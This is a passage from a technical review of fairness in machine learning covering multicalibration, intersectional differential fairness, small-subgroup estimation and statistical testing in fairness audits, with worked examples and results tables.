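A multicalibrated model will usually have different false positive rates in different groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who predicts the chance of rain on ten winter days, a year ahead, in two cities. The forecast is 0.8 for every day in city A and 0.2 for every day in city B. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both cities.

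City A had two dry days, each with a forecast of 0.8, and city B had eight, each with a forecast of 0.2. If tour operators cancel whenever the forecast is above 0.5, they cancel on every dry day in A and on none in B. The false positive rate, which is calculated over dry days only, is therefore 100% in A and 0% in B. The mayor of A complains that her city's sunny days are as sunny as B's, but nobody could have known a year ahead which days would be dry, and A is the rainier city.

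This is an instance of a general conflict, which several teams had already proved. Let r be the share of a group that has the outcome, a the average score of the members without it, and b the average score of the members with it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to r, so

r = r × b + (1 − r) × a

which rearranges to

r / (1 − r) = a / (1 − b)

If two groups have the same a and the same b, the right-hand side is the same for both, so r must be too. When the outcome is more common in one group than in the other, the groups' average calibrated scores therefore can't match both among people with the outcome and among people without it, unless prediction is perfect (a is 0 and b is 1). In city A, a and b are both 0.8, and each side of the equation equals 4. In city B, both are 0.2, and each side equals 0.25.

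Hébert-Johnson and colleagues choose calibration because the true probabilities are calibrated on every group but usually do not give equal error rates. Forcing the rates to be equal therefore means moving away from the most accurate scores. Their example is a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and it would be absurd to lower the predicted risk for Ashkenazi customers to equalise the false positive rates. The company should also look beyond whether a customer is Ashkenazi. Multicalibration makes it look for differences in risk within both populations, even if the Ashkenazi customers end up with more false positives.

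The case for multicalibration is less clear when the true probabilities are a product of injustice. If past discrimination has kept a community's wages low, its members may really be less likely to repay a loan, and a multicalibrated model will give them low scores. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that someone may want to equalise error rates to counteract this, and they do not offer multicalibration as a remedy for biased data. Multicalibration also gives people little protection when the lender knows little about them. If the lender knows only that applicants belong to the community, and 30% of its members repay, giving every member a score of 0.3 satisfies the definition.

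Someone who does want equal error rates may still benefit from starting with a multicalibrated score. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives an efficient algorithm that turns such a score into decisions that meet a fairness constraint on intersecting groups.

### How much data it takes

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) gives a nearly complete answer to the long-open question of how many records multicalibration requires. It measures the error in a group by taking the gap between score and outcome at each score value, multiplying it by the share of the population that is in the group and has that score, and adding up the results. The multicalibration error is the largest error in any group. Like Kearns and colleagues' measure, this one allows larger gaps in small groups.

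A learner needs about 1/ε³ records to get the error down to ε. Ordinary calibration over the whole population takes only about 1/ε², because a model can satisfy it by giving everyone the overall average. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.01 requires roughly a million records instead of 10,000. The known bound for the original 2017 algorithm is about 1/ε⁷, under which halving the error takes 128 times as many records rather than eight.

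The higher requirement does not apply when the number of groups is fixed. With k groups, there are at most 2^k combinations of group membership, so a learner can estimate the average outcome for each from about 2^k/ε² records in total. As ε shrinks, this grows only as 1/ε². The total can still be large, though. With ten groups and an error of 0.01, it is about ten million records, which is more than 1/ε³.

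The number of records required rises to 1/ε³ once the number of groups grows with the precision demanded, even if only as a power of the logarithm of 1/ε. The proof constructs a population with roughly 1/ε kinds of people whose true rates rise step by step. The groups overlap so that a model with a low multicalibration error must get the rate right for nearly every kind. Estimating each rate takes about 1/ε² records, so estimating all of them takes about 1/ε³.

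The algorithm that first achieved this bound checks every group in turn and draws each score partly at random. According to Okoroafor (2026), Noarov and Roth removed the randomness later in 2026. Okoroafor's *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* deals with families of groups too large to check one by one. Its algorithm finds groups with a standard learning routine and needs about d/ε³ records, where d is the VC dimension of the family. A learner with unlimited computing time needs only about 1/ε³ + d/ε². For a dimension of 100 and an error ε of 0.01, that is 100 million records compared with two million. Okoroafor proved that, when d is at least about 1/ε, any method that makes a reasonable number of calls to such a routine needs these extra records.

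### Why checking can be harder than learning

A regulator may want to measure the multicalibration error of a model that someone else trained. Okoroafor found that, for some families of groups, measuring this error is computationally harder than training a multicalibrated model from scratch.

The difficulty is that a group's scores may be too high in one band and too low in the next, and both errors count towards its total. If the auditor knew which bands were too high and which too low, finding the group with the largest total would be easy, because it would be an ordinary learning problem. But the auditor does not know this, and a model with 100 possible scores allows 2^100 patterns. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can estimate the error closely for every such model and family of groups, even when the learning routine is fast. The developer has an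 easier task than the regulator because the developer can train a model to have small error by construction, while the regulator must audit whatever model it is given.

An outside auditor can still find particular groups with inaccurate scores by taking each score value separately and looking for the group with the largest error there. This requires only two calls to the learning routine per value. Okoroafor gives an efficient estimate of the total error, but it can be off by a factor of up to the square root of the number of score values, or ten for a model with 100. A stricter version of the definition, swap multicalibration, allows a different group at each score value, and an auditor can measure the error under this version efficiently.

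### MCGrad at Meta

The largest reported use of multicalibration is at Meta. In *MCGRAD* (2025), Tax, Haimovich and colleagues describe a method that corrects hundreds of the company's models and produces more than a million scores per second. They had found that many engineers struggled to say which groups a model should protect, so users of MCGrad name only features, such as age and country, and the method searches for the groups.

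MCGrad does this with gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard technique that builds many small trees in sequence, each trained on the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree divides people by a series of yes-or-no questions. MCGrad gives the trees the model's current score as an additional feature, so a branch might contain people under 25 in one country with a score above 0.3. This is a subgroup combined with a band of scores, which is what the 2017 algorithm corrects, and nobody needs to be able to describe the people in it. Each correction changes the scores, so MCGrad trains a new set of trees with the new scores as a feature, and repeats this as long as the error on held-out data keeps falling. If the first round does not help, it leaves the model unchanged.

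Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad against the 2017 algorithm and two other methods on 11 public data sets, starting each time from a logistic regression. On a large number of automatically generated groups, MCGrad lowered the multicalibration error by 56.1% on average, compared with 1.4% for the 2017 algorithm. On short lists of groups that people had chosen beforehand, MCGrad lowered the error by 54% and the 2017 algorithm by 36%, although only the 2017 algorithm had access to the lists. With 1,000 groups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds to correct a score, compared with about 5,000 for the 2017 algorithm.

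MCGrad was first compared at Meta with Platt scaling, which adjusts all of a model's scores with a single S-shaped curve. The comparison used A/B tests, in which each version serves some of the live traffic, on 27 models. The MCGrad version did significantly better in 24 of these tests and replaced the existing one. On another platform, with more than 120 models, MCGrad improved log loss, a measure of error that heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, for 88.7% of the models. The median change was a reduction of 1.39%. In a second period, with 65 models, log loss improved for 80.3%.

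MCGrad made some models worse. In the second period, log loss rose by at least 1.75% for one model in ten. Tax and colleagues examined some of the worst cases from their tests and traced most to engineers' mistakes, such as drawing training and test data from different populations. Stopping early can't protect against that mismatch, because the held-out data don't resemble the people the model will score.

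The results from live use are good evidence that multicalibration can benefit companies enough to justify adopting it. They are weaker evidence about fairness, because log loss and the other measures reported for these models are calculated over all users together. Only the tests on public data report results for subgroups.

Theoretical results for the method have begun to appear. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* that the multicalibration error on the training data shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Their guarantee for new data is much weaker, since halving the bound takes 64 times as many records. Their experiments confirmed that boosting needs to stop early. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) showed in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that the trees must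 be able to confine a correction to one band of scores. They also proved that the final scores need rounding, because otherwise nearly every person may have a slightly different score, and the calibration error at each exact score can be arbitrarily large.

### When a separate correction helps

A well-trained model may already be multicalibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose a neural network has the lowest squared error possible for its size but gives inaccurate scores to a group that a much smaller network could pick out. Attaching the smaller network as a correction would produce a slightly larger network with substantially lower error. Such a drop can happen at only a limited number of sizes, because the error can't fall below zero. At all other sizes,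 the network with the lowest squared error is multicalibrated for every group that the much smaller networks can pick out.

The theorem assumes that training finds a network with almost the lowest possible error, and it does not account for limited data. Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading it as a promise that fairness takes no extra effort.

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, put the question to a practical test. They trained more than 1,000 models on five data sets in table form, such as census and credit records, and applied multicalibration algorithms to them over 40,000 times. For each data set they chose 10 to 20 overlapping groups, most of them defined by one or two attributes. They also tried isotonic regression, which replaces the scores with the best-fitting curve that never decreases and uses no information about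 groups. These are the calibration errors in the worst group on MEPS, a survey of medical expenditure:

| Model | No correction | 2017 algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.218 |
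| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |

The first three models were well calibrated overall, and no correction improved their worst group by a statistically significant amount. The other three were not well calibrated, and the 2017 algorithm helped them a great deal. Isotonic regression did nearly as well for naive Bayes, but not for the decision tree or the support vector machine. The 2017 algorithm's result is the same in every row, apparently because the best setting gave all the data to the correction step and left none to train the model. This lowered the neural network's accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%.

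Hansen and colleagues found a similar pattern on most of the other tables. The exception was a set of mortgage applications, where correction reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for models that are usually well calibrated. In one case there, the best setting for the worst group lowered accuracy by about 2%. This is consistent with the 2017 theorem, which compares a model before and after correction, not with what else the developer could have done with the data. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) also reports a trade-off between calibration and overall accuracy in its numerical results.

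Correction was more useful for images and text. The 2017 algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, at best from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that classifies medical images. These data sets are larger, so setting some records aside for correction does less harm. But isotonic regression gave a lower worst-group error than the 2017 algorithm (0.032 compared with 0.043) for a model that detects toxic comments.

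Later work with decision trees gave better results. Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, corrected models with a single round of very small trees, using the score and a list of groups as features. This lowered the multicalibration error in five of six tasks. The exception was predicting travel times, where the original model was already good. In predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, the calibration error of the worst group fell from 0.282 to 0.087.

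That improvement is little evidence against Hansen and colleagues, because the starting point was a poorly calibrated linear model, a kind they would also correct. Jin and colleagues also tried a simple linear correction that aims only at the right average score in each group, and it reached 0.094 on the same task.

The results from Meta are harder to reconcile. Tax and colleagues dispute the claims that isotonic regression is often good enough and that multicalibration may reduce accuracy. On the groups Hansen and colleagues had chosen, Tax and colleagues found that isotonic regression lowered the multicalibration error by only 16%, compared with 54% for MCGrad. All 27 models in the A/B tests were boosted trees that engineers had already calibrated with Platt scaling, so poor starting models can't easily explain the gains there.

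Part of the disagreement comes from how the two teams measure error. Hansen and colleagues report the gap between scores and outcomes in the worst group. Tax and colleagues divide the gap by the chance variation expected in a group of that size, so their figure measures the strength of the evidence for miscalibration. In a data set of three million people, a gap of one percentage point can be overwhelming evidence of miscalibration and still make little difference to anyone in the group. An advertising system that makes a million predictions a second may gain from correcting such a gap, while a hospital with 11,000 records may do better to use them all for training.

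## The same standard for every combination of protected attributes

The approaches described so far guarantee little for very small groups. Kearns and colleagues allow larger gaps in smaller groups, and multicalibration leaves out every group below a minimum size. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) argue that a small group deserves the same protection as a large one. Their subgroup collection is also easier to state. Once the protected attributes are chosen, G contains every intersectional cell, meaning every combination of one value from each attribute.

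### The case for small cells

Foulds and colleagues start from the argument, made by Crenshaw and later feminist scholars, that racism, sexism and other forms of oppression interlock. They conclude that a fairness definition should protect each combination of attributes as well as each attribute alone, and should protect minorities in particular, because discrimination often harms them most.

Kearns and colleagues' weighting by group size fails this last requirement. Foulds and colleagues still consider it a valid notion of fairness, which one could defend by adding up benefits over the whole population, but they object that it does not express what intersectional scholars and activists have asked for.

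Foulds and colleagues also want to compare outcomes rather than errors. A model that accurately predicts students' grades will reproduce the effects of poverty and racism on those grades, so accurate or calibrated scores can preserve an injustice. They assume that people's potential differs little between groups, and infer that outcomes should usually be similar too. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues would reject that inference for a disease that is more common in one population. Someone who prefers to compare error rates can still hold that small cells deserve equal protection.

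### Differential fairness

Differential fairness limits the ratio of outcome probabilities between any two cells:

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr(outcome | cell i) / Pr(outcome | cell j) ≤ e^ε, for every pair of cells and every outcome

A model that treats all cells alike has an ε (epsilon) of 0. With an ε of 1.1, an outcome can be up to three times as likely in one cell as in another. The formula does not include cell size.

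The definition extends the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US federal regulations. Under this rule, there is evidence of adverse impact if one group's rate of a favourable outcome is less than 80% of another's. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of −ln 0.8, or about 0.223.

Foulds and colleagues work through an invented case of university admissions:

| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
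|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | 562 of 700 (80.3%) |

Between the two genders, the lower admission rate is 94% of the higher one, and between the two races it is 82%, so each attribute alone passes the four-fifths rule. Across the four combinations of gender and race, the lowest rate is 74% of the highest (68.8% against 93.1%), which fails the rule. The corresponding ε is ln(93.1/68.8), or about 0.30.

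But the definition covers every outcome, including rejection. The university rejects 6.9% of applicants in one cell and 31.3% in another, a ratio of 4.53, so the ε of the whole process is ln 4.53 = 1.51. For gender alone it is 0.23, and for race alone 0.87. Counting the unfavourable outcome can therefore raise ε substantially. If a university admitted 99% of one cell and 98% of another, the second cell's rejection rate would be twice the first's and ε would be 0.69, even though nearly everyone got in.

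A difference in rates may also have an innocent explanation, for example if the groups apply to different departments. For such cases, Foulds and colleagues propose applying the limit within each department. This does not guarantee the same limit for the university as a whole, although they state a theorem that it does. Suppose one department admits 90% of every group and another admits 10% of every group, so ε is 0 in both. If nine-tenths of one group apply to the first department and nine-tenths of the other group apply to the second, the university admits 82% of one group and 18% of the other.

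Anyone who doubts that the disparities in the training data are unjust can use a milder measure from the same paper. It subtracts the ε of the training data from the ε of the model, leaving only the disparity that the model adds.

### Why protecting the cells protects broader groups

The main theorem about differential fairness is that a model with a given ε across all combinations of a set of protected attributes has at most that ε for any subset of those attributes. For example, if the limit holds for every combination of race, gender and nationality, it also holds for race and gender together and for gender alone.

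The proof uses the fact that a broader group's rate is the average of its cells' rates, weighted by their size. In the table, race 1's rejection rate of 11.8% lies between the 6.9% and 13.3% of its two cells. An average cannot be higher than the highest cell or lower than the lowest, so the ratio between two broader groups cannot exceed the ratio between the two most extreme cells. The same argument applies to any union of cells, such as Black men and white women together. With ten yes-or-no attributes, an auditor who checks the 1,024 cells has covered all 59,048 groups. The theorem doesn't limit disparities between smaller groups within the cells, so adding age to race and gender can reveal a larger disparity.

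The weighted definition has no such property, because its violations add up. If two separate cells both have rates above the average and each has a violation of exactly γ, the limit, their union has a violation of 2γ. Among the 400 applicants in the earlier example, Black men and white women together therefore have twice the violation of either cell alone. Foulds and colleagues found a mild case in records from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The largest weighted violation was 0.060 across the cells of race and gender but 0.066 for gender alone. Kearns and colleagues avoid the problem by also including the broader groups in the collection.

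Foulds and colleagues train a model with a penalty that grows with ε. On the Adult census data, with race, gender and nationality as protected attributes, this lowered ε from 1.65 to 0.43 and accuracy from 83.9% to 81.1%. These values of ε come from the model's predicted probabilities. For its yes-or-no decisions, ε fell only from 2.12 to 1.60, which still allows one outcome to be five times as likely in one cell as in another. The penalty worked better on COMPAS, where the ε of the decisions fell from 0.90 to 0.21 and accuracy from 70.0% to 68.6%.

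### Error rates and worst-case ratios

*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) applies the same limit to error rates. It replaces the probability of an outcome with the true positive rate (the share of people with a positive label whom the model labels positive), the false positive rate, or both. The subset theorem still holds because a broader group's error rate is also an average over its cells. Every cell must have members and a rate above zero.

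One analysis of the Adult data divided people into 20 cells by gender, race and two age bands, and estimated an ε of about 8.14 for false positives. Taken literally, that value means the false positive rate in one cell is more than 3,400 times the rate in another. No rate can exceed 100%, so the lowest must be below 0.03%, which in most cells would mean that the model made no false positives.

Morina and colleagues then corrected the model's decisions without retraining it. They flipped some decisions at random, with different probabilities in each cell, which cut the largest ratio by a factor of 400 and brought ε down to 2.15. The average loss from errors rose only from 0.1416 to 0.1423 on the training data. Such a small increase suggests that the enormous ratio reflected very few people. The method also requires each person's protected attributes at the time of the decision, and it leaves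 some decisions to chance. Using a separate cut-off score for each cell avoids the randomness but raised the average loss to 0.1540.

A simpler version uses a ratio instead of ε. In *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021) divide the lowest value of a measure in any cell by the highest. In their example, the true positive rates range from 0.5 to 0.944, so the ratio is 0.53, which is equivalent to an ε of 0.64 for that rate alone. Their method also works for rankings, where the measure can be a cell's share of the top places divided by its share of the population, or the average attention its members' positions attract.

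The worst-case ratio requires everyone to belong to exactly one cell, so someone who is half Black and half white doesn't fit, and continuous attributes such as age must be split into bands. It also requires a reliable rate for every cell, and Ghosh and colleagues leave very small cells to future work. Němeček and colleagues also criticize such ratios for requiring every subgroup to be evaluated, however sparse the data.

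### When a cell's rate is zero

If a model accepts nobody in one cell and somebody in another, the ratio between their acceptance rates is infinite. This happens with the 400 applicants, where ε is 0 for each attribute alone but infinite for the cells. That infinite ε is informative because each cell has 100 people. But a cell of five people can easily have no acceptances by chance, and a cell with no records has no measurable rate.

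Subgroups shrink quickly as protected attributes are combined. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018), the smallest subgroup in the Adult data has 9,216 people when gender is the only attribute, 963 when nationality is added, and five when race is added as well.

The simplest remedy is Dirichlet smoothing, which adds a small number α of imaginary people with each outcome to every cell. With two outcomes, the estimated acceptance rate becomes

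(number accepted + α) / (number in the cell + 2α)

Suppose a model accepts none of the five people in one cell and 30% of a very large cell. With an α of 1, the small cell's estimated rate is 1/7, or 14%, and ε for acceptance is 0.74. With an α of 0.1, the estimated rate is 1.9% and ε is 2.75, and with an α of 0.01, ε is about 5. Smoothing makes ε finite, but in a cell this small, the auditor's choice of α largely determines its value.

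Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, found this on real data. They trained a model to predict poverty from the 1990 US census, whose roughly 2.5 million records gave them a reliable value of ε for eight protected attributes. They also estimated ε from samples of 2,000 people. The smoothed estimates changed a lot with α but hardly varied between sets of attributes whose true values of ε were very different. Smoothing also gives a cell with no records a rate of one half, so if the worst-treated cell is missing from the sample, the estimate will not reflect how that cell is treated.

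Larger samples reduce the problem, since α matters less as a cell gains data. With a fixed sample, an auditor can use information from related cells. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* proposes a hierarchical logistic regression. One part of the model predicts each cell's rate from the separate attributes, so that the rates for women and for Black people inform the estimate for Black women. A second part lets a cell depart from this prediction when the cell has enough data to justify doing so. The method also produces a range of plausible values for ε.

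To test this, Foulds and colleagues estimated ε from 1% of the records and compared the results with estimates from the full data. These were the average errors:

| Method | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2.105 | 0.541 |
| Dirichlet smoothing | 0.740 | 0.485 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.572 | 0.208 |
| Hierarchical version | 0.341 | 0.393 |

The reference value was the median estimate of all the models on the full data, so the table partly measures agreement among models. The gain over raw counts on Adult is still large. But the hierarchical model pulls the estimate for a small subgroup towards what its separate attributes predict. If the model being evaluated treats indigenous immigrant women far worse than it treats women, immigrants or indigenous people generally, and the data include only five such women, the estimate will understate the harm.

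An auditor could also ask whether a disparity is larger than chance would produce. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes tests that adapt to the size of each subgroup.

### Estimating cells from single attributes

Single-attribute rates are much easier to estimate than cell rates, and Molina and Loiseau examined when the single-attribute rates are enough. For one outcome, such as acceptance, the cells' ε is exactly the sum of the single-attribute ε values if the attributes are independent of one another both in the population and among those accepted.

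For example, suppose the four combinations of sex and age are equally large groups, and a model accepts 50% of younger men, 40% of younger women, 40% of older men and 32% of older women. These rates meet the condition. Women's acceptance rate is 0.8 times men's, and older people's is 0.8 times younger people's, so each attribute just passes the four-fifths rule, with an ε of 0.223. But older women's rate is only 0.64 times younger men's, which gives an ε of 0.446 across the four groups. If a third attribute also multiplied acceptance rates by 0.8, the lowest group's rate would be 0.51 times the highest's.

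Even when protected attributes are independent in the population, a model can have equal acceptance rates across each attribute and unequal rates across their combinations. If a model accepts 75 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, Black men and white women, and 25 of 100 in each of the other two, Black women and white men, then race and sex are independent among the applicants but not among those accepted. Each attribute alone has an ε of 0, but the four combinations have an ε of ln 3, or about 1.10.

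The version of the result that covers all outcomes at once has even stricter conditions. For a yes-or-no decision, the attributes must be independent of one another among both the accepted and the rejected, which is possible only if at most one attribute is related to the decision. Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that real data almost never meet their conditions.

They therefore derived a bound that holds more generally but allows exceptions. Pick a decision at random, then pick two people at random from those who received it, and compare their cells. The ratio between the cells stays within the limit except with probability δ (delta). The limit on its logarithm is

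2√2 × s / √δ + the sum of the single-attribute values

Here s measures how far the attributes are from the two kinds of independence, and it is zero when both hold. Its accuracy depends on the total number of records, not the number in each cell. With δ at 0.1, the first term is about nine times s, so even an s of 0.1 more than doubles the permitted ratio. Molina and Loiseau call their bounds "not very effective", and in the experiments on census data the bound was far above the true value.

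The exceptions can also leave small cells unprotected. A cell with 1% of the people who received a decision appears in only about 2% of the random comparisons, so a δ of 0.1 allows every comparison involving that cell to be an exception. Molina and Loiseau defend this by pointing out that a company may otherwise sacrifice accuracy to guarantee fairness for clients it will almost never have. Foulds and colleagues argued that being in a rare group should not reduce a person's protection.

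Their approximation is more useful than the bound. It merges attributes into larger combinations as long as the data contain every outcome for each combination, then adds up their values. In samples of up to 2,000 people, it tracked the true ε better than Dirichlet smoothing did, and it converges to the true value as the data grow.

### Combining the cells into one score

A developer choosing between models usually needs a single number, even with reliable rates for every cell. Both ε and the worst-case ratio use only the two most extreme cells. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is one choice among many. A score can compare each cell with every other cell or with the average, then add up the gaps, take the largest, or count those above a threshold. It can also give some cells more weight.

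Suppose two models have these true positive rates in four cells:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Largest gap | Pairs with a gap above 0.25 | Pairs with a gap above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The largest gap is the same for both models. Model A performs badly on one cell and equally well on the others, while model B's performance varies across nearly all cells. Model A is fairer if all gaps above 0.25 matter, and model B is fairer if only gaps above 0.6 do.

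Monnier and colleagues found similar reversals in practice. They trained seven standard models on the Adult data and compared true positive rates across ten cells of sex and race. A support vector machine was the fairest of the seven when scored by the largest gap between any two cells, but the most biased when scored by the number of pairs with a gap above 0.2, and also by the number above 0.3. Each model came first on at least one score.

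The disagreement tends to grow with the number of cells. On 1,000 randomly generated sets of rates, the rank correlations between scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four cells and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight. Random rates may not resemble those of real models, but the Adult results show that the problem also occurs with real data.

Monnier and colleagues recommend choosing the score according to the harm at stake. They suggest counting only large gaps in false positive rates when the harm is wrongful imprisonment, and adding up all the gaps when it is widespread income inequality. Foulds and colleagues' position suggests using the worst case, since an average over 1,000 cells can look good while one cell does very badly. However, the worst case often depends on the cells with the least data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) instead scores each subgroup's disparity using a confidence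 interval and averages the scores over all non-empty subgroups.

### Comparing only the most unequal cells

Comparing every pair of cells during training is slow. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 cells and 523,776 pairs. Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2026), in *Judiciously Reducing Sub-group Comparisons for Learning Intersectional Fair Representations*, tested whether fewer comparisons would be enough. They studied systems that rank people, such as candidates for a job interview or for medical support, and adjusted the data before training the ranking model. One strategy, "extremes", compares just two cells that differ on every attribute, such as European men and non-European women. Another, "dynamic", compares whichever pair has the largest measured gap.

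On a medical survey with three protected attributes, the most disadvantaged cell held 1% of the top 100 places before any correction. One of the two adjustment methods raised its share to 2% whether it compared all pairs or only the extremes, but training took 3,609 seconds for all pairs and 98 seconds for the extremes. The other method raised the share to 4% with all pairs and 6% with the extremes. However, using only the extremes made the ranking much less accurate, lowering its quality score from 0.75 to 0.48, compared with 0.71 for all pairs.

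No strategy was best in every test. When the most disadvantaged cell was too small to use, Rus and colleagues replaced the extremes with larger cells that were also opposites. This helped in some tests, but on COMPAS one method then produced a ranking less fair than the one in the original data.

The "extremes" strategy assumes that disadvantages accumulate, so people with every disadvantage are worst off and everyone else falls in between. It would miss the disparity among the 400 applicants, because Black men and white women have the same acceptance rate, and so do Black women and white men. The "dynamic" strategy would find the gap, but it has to measure every cell first, and in the experiments it took about as long to train as comparing all pairs.

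## Reporting only disparities that survive a statistical test

In small subgroups, chance alone often produces large gaps. An auditor who reports such a gap accuses the developer of a disparity that would probably not appear in a new sample. If the developer then retrains the model to remove the gap, the model may become less accurate without any benefit. Some researchers therefore want an audit to report a subgroup only when its disparity can be statistically distinguished from chance, after correcting for the number of subgroups searched. The subgroup collection G can then be very large, because the test limits what the auditor reports.

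Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that comparing a measured gap with a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, for example, an auditor would ignore an 8-point gap in a subgroup of 10,000 people, even though a gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

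### A thousand tests at once

To test one subgroup, the auditor assumes that the model's true rate there is the same as elsewhere, then calculates the probability, called the p-value, that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one. If the auditor reports every gap with a p-value below 5%, each fair subgroup has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, so a search of 1,000 fair subgroups will produce about 50 false alarms.

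The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 1,000 subgroups then needs a p-value below 0.00005, and the chance of even one false alarm is at most 5%. The cost is a loss of statistical power, the probability that a test detects a disparity of a given size when it exists. The number of people needed in a subgroup is proportional to

(z for the significance level + z for the power)²

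where each z is a distance on the bell curve, in standard errors. For a 5% test, the first z is 1.96, and the correction raises it to 4.06. For 80% power, the second z is 0.84. The square therefore rises from 7.8 to 24.0, so the auditor needs about three times as much data.

Suppose a model accepts 50% of applicants overall but only 40% of one subgroup. An auditor who tests only that subgroup needs about 200 of its members for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Correcting for 1,000 tests raises that number to about 600. With only 200 members, the corrected test has about a 10% chance of detecting the gap. Searching a million subgroups would raise the number needed only to about 1,000, but most subgroups in such a large collection have very few members.

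The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm among all the subgroups tested. An auditor who can tolerate a few false alarms may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups flagged. In the standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold equal to its rank times the permitted rate, divided by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests and a permitted rate of 10%, the threshold is 0.0001 for the smallest p-value and 0.005 for the fiftieth smallest. The auditor finds the last p-value that is within its threshold, and flags that subgroup and all those ranked before it.

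Suppose a model harms 100 of 1,000 subgroups, and the auditor has enough data on each for 80% power without a correction. If the tests are independent, the expected results are roughly these:

| Rule | Harmed subgroups flagged (of 100) | Fair subgroups flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% level | 80 | 45 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% rate | 51 | 5 |
| Bonferroni, 5% level | 10 | 0.05 |

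### What overlap does to the corrections

Subgroups such as women and Black women share members, so their tests are not independent. Without a correction, 1,000 fair subgroups still produce 50 false alarms on average, but the false alarms come in clusters. If a sample happens to include many rejected Black women over forty, the measured rates for Black women, for women over forty and for Black people over forty all fall. One audit may therefore produce hundreds of false alarms and another none.

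The Bonferroni correction is valid however the subgroups overlap, but it is stricter than necessary when they overlap heavily. If the 1,000 subgroups all contained the same people, the auditor would be running only one test but would still require a p-value below 0.00005 instead of 0.05.

The usual guarantee for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires the tests to be independent or to have a particular kind of positive dependence. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, proved that tests on overlapping subgroups have this dependence in large samples when the measure is a yes-or-no result, such as acceptance. They assume that the auditor knows the comparison rate in advance and that no subgroup is vanishingly small. They expect the procedure to work more generally.

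Even when the guarantee holds, overlap makes the false discovery rate harder to interpret. A large disparity among young Black men can lead to correct flags for men under 25, Black people under 25, Black men and several other groups that contain them. If nine such flags are correct and a tenth, on an unrelated subgroup, is false, only 10% of the flags are false, but so is one of the two distinct disparities the audit reports.

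### Scanning a million subgroups

In *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, Zhang and Neill (2016) search for the subgroup whose scores are most clearly too high or too low. They define a subgroup by choosing one or more values of each feature, such as "aged 18 to 35, Black or Hispanic, any income". A feature with five values allows 2⁵ − 1 = 31 choices, so four such features give 31⁴ = 923,521 subgroups.

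For each subgroup, they calculate how much better the scores would fit the outcomes if everyone's odds were multiplied by the same number q:

score = the largest value, over all q, of [ log q × (number with the outcome) − Σ log(1 − p + qp) ]

Here p is a person's predicted probability, and the sum runs over the subgroup's members. Suppose a subgroup has 100 people, each with a predicted probability of 0.3, and 50 of them have the outcome. The best q is 2.33, which raises the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, and the subgroup's score is 8.7. A subgroup of ten people with the same rates scores only 0.87.

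Checking every subgroup would take too long, so the subset scan improves the choice for one feature at a time, in random order, until the score stops rising. While the choices for the other features are fixed, the form of the score lets the scan rank this feature's values so that only a few of its 31 choices can be best. The scan is fast, but it can miss the highest-scoring subgroup.

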